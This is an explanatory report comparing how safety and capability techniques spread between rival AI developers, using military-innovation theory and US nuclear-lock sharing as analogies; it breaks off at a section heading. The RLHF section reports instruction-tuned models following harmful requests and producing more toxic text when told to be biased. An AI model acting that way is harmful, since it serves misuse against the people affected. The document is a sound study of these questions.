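# How safety techniques spread between competing AI developers, compared with capabilities

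## What counts as a technique spreading from one AI developer to another?

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They compete for customers, staff and investment, and they copy one another. When one developer finds a way to make models more capable, its rivals often have something similar within months. Developers also invent ways to make models safer, and it matters how fast these reach competitors, because a safeguard that only its inventor uses doesn't make other developers' models safer.

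A *capability technique* is a method that developers use mainly to let a model do more, or do the same things more cheaply. A *safety technique* is one they use mainly to detect, prevent or limit harmful behaviour or misuse. Both definitions include "mainly" because some methods serve both purposes.

### The developers and how they make a model

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade company safety practice twice a year, covers nine developers. Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's laboratory Google DeepMind), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), and one, Mistral, is French. The index does not cover Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to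 closed models, which they keep on their own servers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models, and that advances in closed systems often inform open research.

All of these companies build models in roughly the same order, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what users ask. Next, in post-training, staff show the model examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises those they do not. They alternate this with testing until they are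 satisfied with the results. Then they connect the model to other software (a chat window, web search, filters), release it and monitor how people use it.

Capability and safety techniques turn up side by side along the whole path.

| Step | Capability technique | Safety technique |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | More data and computing power | Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data |
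| Post-training | Reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems with checkable answers | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Testing | Benchmarks of skill, to guide further training | Evaluations of whether the model could help with, say, a biological weapon |
| Release | Tools that let the model plan and act | Filters that block harmful inputs and outputs |
| After release | Updates based on user feedback | Monitoring for misuse |

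An *evaluation* here is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a *training safeguard* is a change to training meant to make behaviour safer. Two other kinds of safety technique apply at more than one step. Developers can use *interpretability tools* in testing or monitoring to examine a model's internal activity and learn what it represents or is about to do. A *safety framework* is a published policy that links dangerous levels of capability to required protections and is supposed to govern the whole process.

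### Five stages of spread

To ask whether a rival "has" a technique is to ask something vague. It could mean any of the following:

1. **The rival knows of it.** Its staff have read the paper, or a new colleague has told them about it.
2. **The rival reproduces it in research.** The method works on an experimental model that no customer touches.
3. **The rival uses it on a released model.**
4. **The rival uses it on all its models**, including the cheap versions and those that only its own employees can reach.
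5. **The rival keeps using it under pressure**, when a competitor is about to launch something better, or when the technique delays a release or irritates paying customers.

Swanson's *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated* reviews several similar sequences from research on business software, including one with six steps: awareness, interest, trial, commitment, limited deployment and general deployment. Some writers add "routinization", when a tool becomes so much a part of the work that people stop noticing it. This is the closest match in the older literature to the fifth stage, though the match is loose. A firm has a reason to keep a database because it makes the firm's own work easier every day, whereas a safety technique may mostly protect outsiders while the burden falls on the developer. Pledges by developers to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits spread to four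 companies but failed at the fifth stage. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided theirs, some citing what competitors were doing.

How far an innovation appears to have spread can depend on which stage of adoption is counted. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) compared when firms acquired three software technologies with when they deployed them, and called the difference the "assimilation gap". The gap was moderate for relational databases and for a family of high-level programming languages. It was very wide for computer-aided software engineering tools, which automate parts of programming, because many firms had acquired them but few had deployed them. Counting purchases would have greatly overstated how many firms used these tools. Fichman and Kemerer recommended recording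 the date of deployment as well as, or instead of, the date of acquisition. They also expected wide gaps where a technology is hard to learn, which is one reason to consider whether an organisation is able to absorb an innovation as well as whether it wants to.

### Adoption on paper

Suppose a developer called Alder tests every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Specialists spend three weeks on the test, and a bad result delays the launch. A rival, Birch, then publishes a policy with almost the same wording as Alder's. At Birch, two engineers run a public multiple-choice quiz on the model the weekend before launch, as they did before the policy existed. Birch has not set a failing score, and nobody who could delay the launch reads the result.

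Birch has engaged in *paper adoption*, which means announcing a practice without changing what the organisation does. An observer would count two adopters by looking at policies but only one by looking at delayed launches. Birch's managers aren't necessarily lying, because they may fully intend to hire the specialists next year.

Real counts raise the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues found that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number a year before. They describe these documents as setting out measures that developers *intend* to implement, so the count is good evidence that the idea of a framework spread but weak evidence about anything from the third stage onward. For example, the Future of Life Institute found danger thresholds in xAI's policy but no procedure linking a breach to a release decision.

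### Adoption lag and capability gap

"How far behind" a developer is can mean two things. The *adoption lag* is the time between one developer's first use of a technique and a rival's. The *capability gap* is how long ago the leading model reached a trailing model's current level.

The adoption lag for a technique can differ from the capability gap between two developers. In an invented example, a developer called Alder releases a model in January that scores 50 on a general test, and another in July that scores 60. The July model is the first that Alder trained with a new method for step-by-step reasoning. A competitor called Birch learns the method and uses it on a model released in October, but Birch has fewer chips and poorer data, so its model scores only 50. The adoption lag is three months, from July to October. The capability gap is nine months, because Alder had already reached 50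 in January.

A third company, Cedar, never learns the method. Instead, it trains its own model on the outputs of Alder's July model, which is called *distillation*, and in October it releases a model that scores 60. Cedar's capability gap is three months, but its adoption lag is undefined because it never adopted the method. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have produced highly capable models by distillation from as few as 1,000 examples, and distillation can transfer capabilities from closed models as well as open ones.

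The size of the capability gap also depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes the backward-looking gap defined above from a forward-looking one, which is a forecast of how long the trailing developer will take to reach today's best model. The gap also varies by test. By the same analyst's calculations, a single Kimi model trailed by about a month and a half on one index and by about five months on another. Finally, the gap depends on whether a model is dated from its internal availability or its public announcement. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of the company's Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement, but for most models outsiders don't know the internal date.

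Most safety techniques have no agreed score on which a trailing company could be "nine months behind", so the lag is usually the only quantity available. A fair comparison is therefore between a safety lag and a capability lag. A safety lag and a capability gap are different quantities, and Cedar shows how misleading it could be to compare them.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The definitions depend on an observer being able to tell a safety technique from a capability technique. This can be hard, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example.

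It came out of a worry about safety. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the observation that people often cannot write down what they want from a machine. No one has a formula for a well-scrambled egg, and a machine that pursues a rough formula may score well on it while doing something nobody asked for. Their method replaces the formula with human judgement. A person watches two clips of the machine's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate "reward model" learns to predict such choices, using the rule

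P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip A. If A's total exceeds B's by 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is about 73%; if by 3, about 95%. The machine trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, the person judges new clips, and the cycle repeats. About an hour of human judgement was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip. The team came from both OpenAI and DeepMind, so between those two companies the technique hardly had to spread at all.

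Five years later, OpenAI used RLHF to improve a product, its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The contractors preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, the RLHF-trained model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The additional training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

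RLHF lowered scores on some standard language tests. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax, which is the money, speed or usefulness that a developer gives up for safety. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining data back in, and they warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." RLHF had a low tax and a large capability side effect, meaning a gain in capability that comes with a safety technique.

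Making the models more useful did not automatically make them safe, though. The new models followed harmful instructions as well as harmless ones. When a user told them to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The team noted that the same procedure could train a model to refuse such requests, but left that for later work. A rival that copied RLHF only to get a more helpful assistant might therefore have copied very little protection against misuse.

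Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, concede that no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and the largest group, 31 papers, concerned better ways of using human feedback. Counting those papers as capability research would cut the companies' apparent safety output by more than a third. The least bad solution is to classify each use of an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is then a training safeguard when it teaches a model to refuse to help someone plan a poisoning, and a capability technique when it teaches the model to write better emails.

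### Why the comparison is hard

Public test results show what a model can do. Developers publish scores at launch because good scores attract customers, and outside groups run their own tests within days. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks, but scaling01 found that none of them concerned safety. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of the leading models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that there are no standardised data for tracking progress on qualities such as fairness and privacy.

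Scores measure what a model can do but reveal little about how its developer trained it, and training methods are often trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore measure only the capability gap well. They may find it as hard to determine when a rival first used a particular capability technique as when it adopted a safety technique.

For safety techniques, outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. They know least about models that companies use only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the fourth stage of spread is very hard to observe. Companies have also been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the team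 rewrote many of its questions and added new companies, including xAI, which scored 14. But the team also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to share. A company can likewise stop reporting a safety practice while continuing to use it unchanged.

A company that has published nothing about a safety technique may still use it. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself: the method may also make models more capable and so help a competitor, the details may help attackers, or the researchers may not want to write a paper. Asking companies directly provides only some of the missing information. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index answered its 2026 survey, and xAI, which had answered before, did not. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor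 practice, and that it has to take the companies' own reports as true.

Disclosure can also make a practice look more widespread than it is. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish risk evaluations, but often with too little detail about the method for anyone else to repeat them. A "biological risk" entry in a launch document could refer to Alder's three weeks of specialist work or to Birch's weekend quiz.

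## Why do some organisations copy a rival's innovation quickly while others cannot?

Military history is a better source for a general theory of how rivals copy innovations than the AI industry, where so much stays private. Armies and navies have copied one another for centuries, and historians can often establish when a country acquired a new weapon and whether it learned to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, set out an influential theory that he called *adoption-capacity theory*. He argued that a country that wants a rival's innovation needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it.

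### Money and organisational change

The *financial intensity* of an innovation is the amount of resources an organisation must mobilise to adopt it. The cost of each unit matters most, so aircraft carriers have a much higher financial intensity than rifles. Commercial uses lower an innovation's financial intensity. As Horowitz pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), nineteenth-century armies could move troops by rail partly because railway companies had built dense networks for merchants who wanted to ship goods quickly.

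*Organisational capital* is an organisation's capacity to change how it works. In armed forces it lies in doctrine, education and training, not in equipment. An innovation requires a lot of it when adopters have to reward different skills or take status away from the people in charge. An air force run by fighter pilots can adopt a faster fighter without much trouble, but a drone that makes those pilots less important is harder to adopt, even if it is cheaper. Horowitz gives the US Air Force's hesitation over uncrewed aircraft as an example.

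A country adopts an innovation successfully if it has as much of both as that innovation requires. A country that falls short can look for a countermeasure, rely on an ally that has the innovation, or stay out of the contest.

The theory would be circular if success in adopting were the only sign of organisational capital. Horowitz therefore looked for signs that are visible before the innovation appears, and used three:

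- *Critical task focus* is how narrowly an organisation defines its job. Trouble comes when its members confuse their goal with their usual way of reaching it. The US Army in Vietnam relied on overwhelming firepower, counted bodies to measure progress, and found it hard to take up counterinsurgency. The US Marines defined their job more broadly.
- *Experimentation* is the effort that an organisation puts into trying new methods. Horowitz estimated it from budgets.
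- *Organisational age* matters because, over the years, more people acquire a stake in existing methods and the power to block new ones. For a national military, Horowitz started the clock at the last change of regime or defeat in a major war. For a militant group he started it at the group's founding.

A narrow focus, little experimentation and a high age all point to low organisational capital.

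Horowitz estimated how much organisational capital an innovation demands from how much the first mover had. This is a weak point because, if the first mover happened to be very flexible, the innovation will appear to need flexibility even if a less flexible organisation could have adopted it. A *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies argues more broadly that Horowitz never defines organisational capital precisely, so an analyst may end up inferring it from success after all.

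Innovations spread more slowly when they require a lot of money or a lot of reorganisation, but the two requirements favour different organisations. Horowitz said in an interview, CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), that expensive innovations tend to increase the advantage of those who are already rich. Innovations that require deep reorganisation can instead make a leader's well-practised routines a handicap, and they tend to give the first mover a longer lead.

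| Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Who adopts | First mover's advantage | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few: rich and adaptable powers | Longest | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich powers, with poorer ones following if costs fall | Short against rich rivals, long against poor ones | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | New and flexible groups, while established ones struggle | Long against established rivals | Suicide terrorism |
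| Low | Low | Almost anyone who wants it | Shortest | None |

Horowitz's fourth case, the battleship, makes medium financial and organisational demands. The empty cell in the bottom row is a gap for this report, because an inexpensive safety technique that needs little reorganisation would belong there.

### Carriers, battleships and nuclear weapons

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and its officers at first saw the carrier mainly as a base for aircraft that spotted targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and strike targets itself. Other countries found carrier warfare hard to copy even after its value was clear. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and Horowitz judged in 2018 that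 China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent. Albert Chavez notes in a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Horowitz's book that most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles that could threaten carriers.

The aircraft carrier is good evidence that an organisation can own a technology without being able to use it. Fichman and Kemerer found a similar gap in business between acquiring software and deploying it. But how rarely carriers were adopted successfully depends on the standard. The Yale reviewer objects that Horowitz counts almost nothing less than an American-style carrier group as successful adoption, and that France's smaller carrier, the *Charles de Gaulle*, could reasonably count too.

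In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose main guns were all big ones and which made older battleships obsolete. Britain had the most old battleships, so it had the most to lose. Germany started well behind, but it had no large outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon, and it gained on Britain. This fits a theory that past success can become a burden.

Nuclear weapons are expensive, but a country can benefit from having a few without rebuilding its armed forces. Horowitz argues that cost kept most countries from building them, that the cost fell as information and experienced scientists spread, and that many countries able to build a bomb chose American protection instead. The last point is about what countries wanted and has little to do with capacity. The Yale reviewer stresses this, noting that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, while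 South Korea abandoned its programme once the United States extended nuclear protection to it. Falling costs may explain how North Korea managed to build a bomb, but not why it has one when much richer countries do not.

### Suicide terrorism, the IRA and ETA

Only a few countries could ever have built carriers or nuclear weapons, so there are few cases to analyse statistically, whereas militant groups are far more numerous. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, also published in 2010, Horowitz treated suicide bombing as a military innovation and asked which groups adopted it. The materials for a bomb cost roughly $150, so money was no obstacle. The organisational demands were heavy, because a group had to recruit and train people for an operation they would not survive, and accept losing members and their experience.

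Horowitz began with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006, then excluded those that had carried out only one attack or killed nobody. That left 233 groups, 41 of which had used suicide bombing. Among religiously motivated groups, the estimated probability of adopting it was 50 to 60% for those up to five years old, 27% at fifteen years, and below 1% at fifty-one. Among other groups, the probability was under 10% at every age, and its decline with age was too small to distinguish from chance.

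Horowitz argues that religious networks explain this difference because they carried *tacit knowledge*, unwritten know-how that people pass on mainly by working together. In the mid-1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but its leader, Osama bin Laden, still sent operatives to learn from the Lebanese group Hezbollah, despite deep theological differences. Members of the Palestinian group Hamas apparently learned from Hezbollah in the same way after Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon in 1992. Nearly every adopter had a direct or indirect link to an earlier one.

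The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, and ETA, which fought for Basque independence from Spain, never adopted suicide attacks. Both had established their methods well before Hezbollah's campaign of the early 1980s. The Provisional IRA dated from 1969 and was organised like a regular army, with brigades, battalions and a general headquarters that controlled important operations. It kept improving the kinds of attack it already used. Horowitz argues that if groups simply chose whatever worked, both should have adopted suicide attacks, since both wanted to inflict casualties and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka had shown that such attacks could succeed against military targets.

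Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca explain the same cases by public support, arguing that the Provisional IRA depended on a population that mass civilian deaths would have alienated. Horowitz answers that the Tamil Tigers were no more closely tied to their population, yet carried out more suicide attacks than any other group between 1981 and 2003. The Provisional IRA's documents fit both explanations. They list members' safety among the marks of a successful operation, which Horowitz takes as a sign of a rigid critical task. But the same list includes public reaction and low civilian casualties, which are reasons not to want suicide attacks at all.

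### The Gillis' objection

In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, scholars of military technology, reanalysed the evidence and concluded that suicide terrorism does not support adoption-capacity theory. Horowitz replied, and their *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015) sets out both sides of the dispute.

They first criticise how Horowitz measured organisational age. He subtracted a group's founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed, so the figure shows only how recently the group was founded. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later has an "age" of 23, although it never had time to grow a bureaucracy. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the tactic was famous and the American response was creating new militant groups. These 18 may have adopted the tactic because of when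 they formed, regardless of how flexible they were.

The Gillis also argue that size is a better measure, because the business research behind the theory mostly concerns the difficulties of big firms. They found that larger groups were either no less likely or more likely to adopt, contrary to what the theory predicts.

The most important objection concerns motive. Horowitz had assumed that groups in constant danger of destruction would all have an interest in a powerful new tactic, which would mean that any group that did not adopt it was unable to. The Gillis propose that suicide bombing appealed mainly to groups whose enemies were too well protected for ordinary attacks. They measured this protection by counting the enemy army's tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. Groups that faced more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide bombing, and once the Gillis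 included this measure, Horowitz's organisational variable lost statistical significance in seven of their nine models. They also found that about 77% of suicide attacks struck security or political targets, which are usually well guarded.

Horowitz defended his measure of age by arguing that the relevant distinction is whether a group formed before or after suicide bombing began in the early 1980s. He ran new tests that accounted for when groups stopped operating. He called size theoretically inappropriate and the Gillis' size categories too crude, since one of them ran from 100 to 1,000 members. He also criticised their measure of motive, because most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, and the number of tanks in an army is a poor measure of how well it guards them. The vehicle data also stopped in 2001, before the decade in which suicide bombing was most common.

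Horowitz is right that counting armoured vehicles is an indirect way to measure motive. But the Gillis' criticism of age as a measure does not depend on their alternative being correct. Horowitz's defence rests mainly on a group's exposure to the tactic, and a group can have more exposure without being less bureaucratic. The statistics therefore give little support to the claim that old organisations are too rigid to change. In separate work, however, the Gillis found that organisational limits slow the spread of drone warfare.

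### Unable to adopt, or no reason to?

A count of adopters does not show whether the remaining organisations were unable to adopt an innovation or saw no reason to. Those that lack the capacity may try and fail, as the Soviet navy did with aircraft carriers, and they benefit from outside help. Help makes no difference to organisations that don't try because they see no reason to, but they can move quickly once their circumstances change.

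The clearest evidence about capacity should therefore come from an organisation that has both the money and the wish to adopt, and the US military comes close in its use of AI. In 2018 Horowitz expected Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, to be fairly easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. He expected more resistance to uses of AI that would change which kinds of officer and weapon mattered most. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that Maven's successor helped American forces choose targets in Iran on a large scale. Image recognition had raised the number of targets operators could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Army aviation, by contrast, first paired helicopters with drones in 2006 and then made little progress for two decades.

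Technical problems also held drones back, so the comparison is imperfect. A physical fitness test involves almost no technology, but the US Army began developing a new one in 2013 and settled on the final version in 2025.

Steckler also found that an organisation with a strong enough reason can develop some of the capacity it lacked. He expects that a war for survival would remove most of the cultural, bureaucratic and political barriers, though not all the industrial and technical ones.

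### Why some weapons are hard to copy

In a later paper, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) also argue that even a willing, well-run country cannot easily copy complex weapons. They compare Imperial Germany, which built battleships comparable to the *Dreadnought*, with China, which was struggling to match American stealth fighters despite advantages that Germany lacked, including huge foreign investment and cyber-espionage. They conclude that the growing complexity of weapons has made imitation harder, by enough to offset the help imitators get from globalisation and better communications.

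Andrea and Mauro Gilli explained to Franz-Stefan Gady why modern weapons are hard to copy in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019). A modern weapon contains hundreds of thousands of components and works under extreme conditions, so a slight impurity in a turbine blade or an error in the flight software can destroy it. Parts also interact, and a perfect component may corrode because of the metal next to it. Stolen designs seldom cover all of this, and the rest is tacit knowledge. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." This knowledge is spread across thousands of engineers and workers, so no single defector can bring it along.

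Mauro Gilli used China's jet engines to answer political scientists who objected that a determined country will find a way to copy a rival's technology. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent over $20 billion on them in the previous decade, but in 2019 its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests, and its engineers did not know why.

Robert Farley, another scholar of military affairs, doubted that the two cases were comparable. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he argued that the *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. A fairer modern comparison would be precision-guided weapons, which also combine existing parts and which China seems to have mastered better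 than stealth. Farley added that the Gillis had left out legal barriers such as export controls.

The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the type of innovation matters, but less than the rise in complexity over 150 years. In the second part of the reply, they added that stealth has spread remarkably slowly even though its scientific principles date from the nineteenth century. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with only one main case from each period. Farley's example of precision weapons is a reason not to assume that everything modern is hard to copy.

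Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the same journal that includes the Gillis' reply. In 2018, Horowitz had already offered an explanation for the limited spread of stealth that overlaps with the Gillis'. He agreed that complexity limits how many countries can copy it, but gave equal weight to its high unit cost and lack of civilian uses. On this view, a complex technology could still spread fast if it had a large commercial market, as AI does.

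### How AI developers differ from armed forces

AI developers hire each other's staff, which armies rarely do. Researchers who change employers take their tacit knowledge with them, so the need for such knowledge, which makes jet engines hard to copy, may be a much lower barrier between two companies in San Francisco. But hiring is not enough. Laksmana's *Imitation Game* (2019) compares Japan between 1868 and 1912 with Indonesia during the Cold War. Japan hired Western military trainers and promoted officers who had learned from them, and about half of its 684 generals and admirals had a background in Western studies. Indonesia sent thousands of officers for American training, but the training did little for their careers. Only about 16% of its army generals had received it, and the army changed little. By analogy, a safety researcher who joins a rival developer will transfer a method only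 if the new employer gives them some authority.

Developers also publish papers and release code, and many buy chips and computing services from the same few suppliers. A firm that tests one developer's models for dangerous abilities can sell the same service to another, which spares the second developer much of the cost of building its own team. Software costs almost nothing to copy. Horowitz noted in 2018 that this should speed the spread of AI, although the computing power needed to train a new system remains a barrier.

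The value of a safety technique is also harder to demonstrate than that of a capability technique. Horowitz dates the spread of each military innovation from a "demonstration point", when a first mover's action makes the innovation's potential reasonably clear to everyone. For the nuclear bomb this was Hiroshima. A new capability technique is demonstrated in a similar way when a model that uses it gets a high score. A safety technique that works may produce only an absence of accidents, and rivals cannot easily tell whether the technique was responsible.

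The largest difference between military innovations and safety techniques is the motive for adopting them. Horowitz built his theory for innovations that help the adopter defeat an enemy, so he could largely assume that organisations wanted them, though the Gillis found that assumption doubtful even for military innovations. A safety technique may give its adopter no such advantage, so lack of interest is a much more likely explanation when a developer doesn't adopt one.

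### What the theories predict for AI developers

These theories support six falsifiable predictions about AI developers. The first three follow from Horowitz's theory, the fourth from the Gillis' argument about incentives, and the last two from their argument about complexity.

1. Expensive techniques, such as weeks of testing by specialists, should reach the best-funded developers first and may never reach the others. It would count against this if small developers took up costly techniques as early as Google or OpenAI did.
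2. Among techniques of similar cost, those that give someone the power to stop a launch should have a longer adoption lag than those that engineers can add to an existing training run. Equal lags would count against this. The lag should run to use on a released model, not to paper adoption.
3. Younger developers should take up organisationally demanding techniques sooner than older ones. xAI, which dates only from 2023, is already one mark against this, because its safety policy does not tie danger thresholds to release decisions. One company proves little, and xAI may simply not have wanted to tie them.
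4. Adoption should follow changes in what a developer stands to gain or lose, such as a damaging incident or a new law, even when its staff and budget stay the same. If developers with strong reasons and ample means still took years, incentives could not be the main explanation.
5. Publication should shorten the lag greatly for a technique that a paper can describe in full, and only slightly for one that depends on tacit knowledge. For techniques that depend on tacit knowledge, the movement of staff should matter more. If outsiders reproduced such techniques from papers alone within a few months, this prediction would fail.
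6. Lags for the most advanced techniques should lengthen as models and the methods for training them become more complex. Steady or shrinking lags would suggest that the Gillis' historical trend does not carry over to AI.

These predictions apply to both capability and safety techniques. Horowitz's theory predicts slower spread for safety techniques only if they cost more or require more reorganisation, and the complexity argument predicts it only if they depend more on tacit knowledge. The most informative case would be a safety technique that is cheap, fully published and easy to add to existing work. If developers did not adopt it but copied harder capability techniques within months, cost, rigidity and complexity could not explain the difference. The most likely explanation would be that they had too little reason to adopt it.

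## When have rivals shared safety technology, and when did they withhold it?

Rivals have little reason to share weapons technology, but the inventor of a safety technology may benefit when a rival adopts it. An accidental Soviet nuclear launch could have killed as many Americans as a deliberate one, so the United States had good reason to want the Soviet Union to keep its weapons under control. To study when such a reason is enough, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four episodes in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). In each, American officials considered giving a rival the technology they used to control their own nuclear weapons. They shared it in two and withheld it in the other two.

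### Locks and sensors

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a code. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) notes that PALs were originally meant to keep America's allies from using the American weapons placed with them. Before the locks existed, American bombs sat on aircraft in Germany and Turkey with a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off. American inspectors visiting one German airfield found that the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When they asked what he would do if the pilot started to leave without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

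The first order to install the locks dates from June 1962. The earliest were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later versions accept codes of six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Engineers placed them deep inside the weapon, so that trying to wire around one would wreck the weapon.

An *environmental sensing device* prevents a weapon from arming until it detects the conditions of real use. For a missile warhead, those are strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration, so a thief would need the missile as well as the warhead.

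The American armed forces were slow to adopt the locks their own country had invented. Commanders resisted them at first, but came to accept them because they could scatter locked weapons in a crisis, making them harder to destroy or capture, and still control their use. In 1974 the secretary of defense learned that many short-range weapons still had no locks, and the forces took two more years to finish installing them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the unlock code at US missile silos was for years eight zeros, which would mean the locks there were installed but provided little real control. The Air Force has denied his account.

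### Four American decisions

Ding's cases differ in how complex the technology was and in how much contact American weapons engineers had had with their counterparts.

| Rival | Period | Technology | Earlier contact | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | Withheld |
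| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular | Shared |

The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about weapons. Both countries could also see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation. American officials shared the idea at about the time their own forces were starting to install the locks.

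In the early 1990s, the Clinton administration decided not to share the technology with China because it feared teaching China too much about American weapons. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes this account from a New York Times report in *No PALs For Paks* (2007).

According to the same report, American officials debated helping Pakistan at least twice, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts were in favour because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfer would break both American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pakistanis suspected that American technology might contain a secret "kill switch" that could turn off their weapons. The United States did give Pakistan other help,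 about $100 million in training and equipment according to *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (Lewis, 2010).

Russia received much more. From 1994, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on the safety and security of warheads under an official exchange. The two groups already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site.

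### Why complex devices are harder to share

In all four cases the United States stood to gain if a rival controlled its own weapons better, so that motive cannot explain why the decisions differed. Ding first looks to the technology for an explanation.

A rival can copy a simple device once it knows the basic idea. A carmaker that sees a rival's seatbelt knows most of what it needs to make its own, without learning anything about the rival's engine. The basic locks on nuclear weapons were similar. Once Soviet engineers knew that the Americans had put a coded switch in the firing circuit, they could design one to suit a Soviet weapon without either side showing the other a warhead.

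Unlike simple devices, complex ones depend on tacit knowledge, so the engineers who built them have to work with the engineers who want them. Explaining a complex device fully also reveals a good deal about the design of the whole weapon, because a lock inside a warhead has to fit the parts around it, and an environmental sensor has to match the flight of a particular missile.

The country receiving the technology also takes a risk. Americans who adapted a lock to a Pakistani warhead would have learned how Pakistan built its warheads, and Pakistan would have had to trust them not to sabotage the work. Each side needs to trust the other, and Ding argues that this trust comes from regular contact between engineers. On this view, even bitter rivals can share simple devices, but they will share complex ones only after their specialists have been in contact for some time.

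The Gillis treated complexity as an obstacle for the imitator. In Ding's account, it also hinders a leader that wants others to imitate it.

### What four cases can establish

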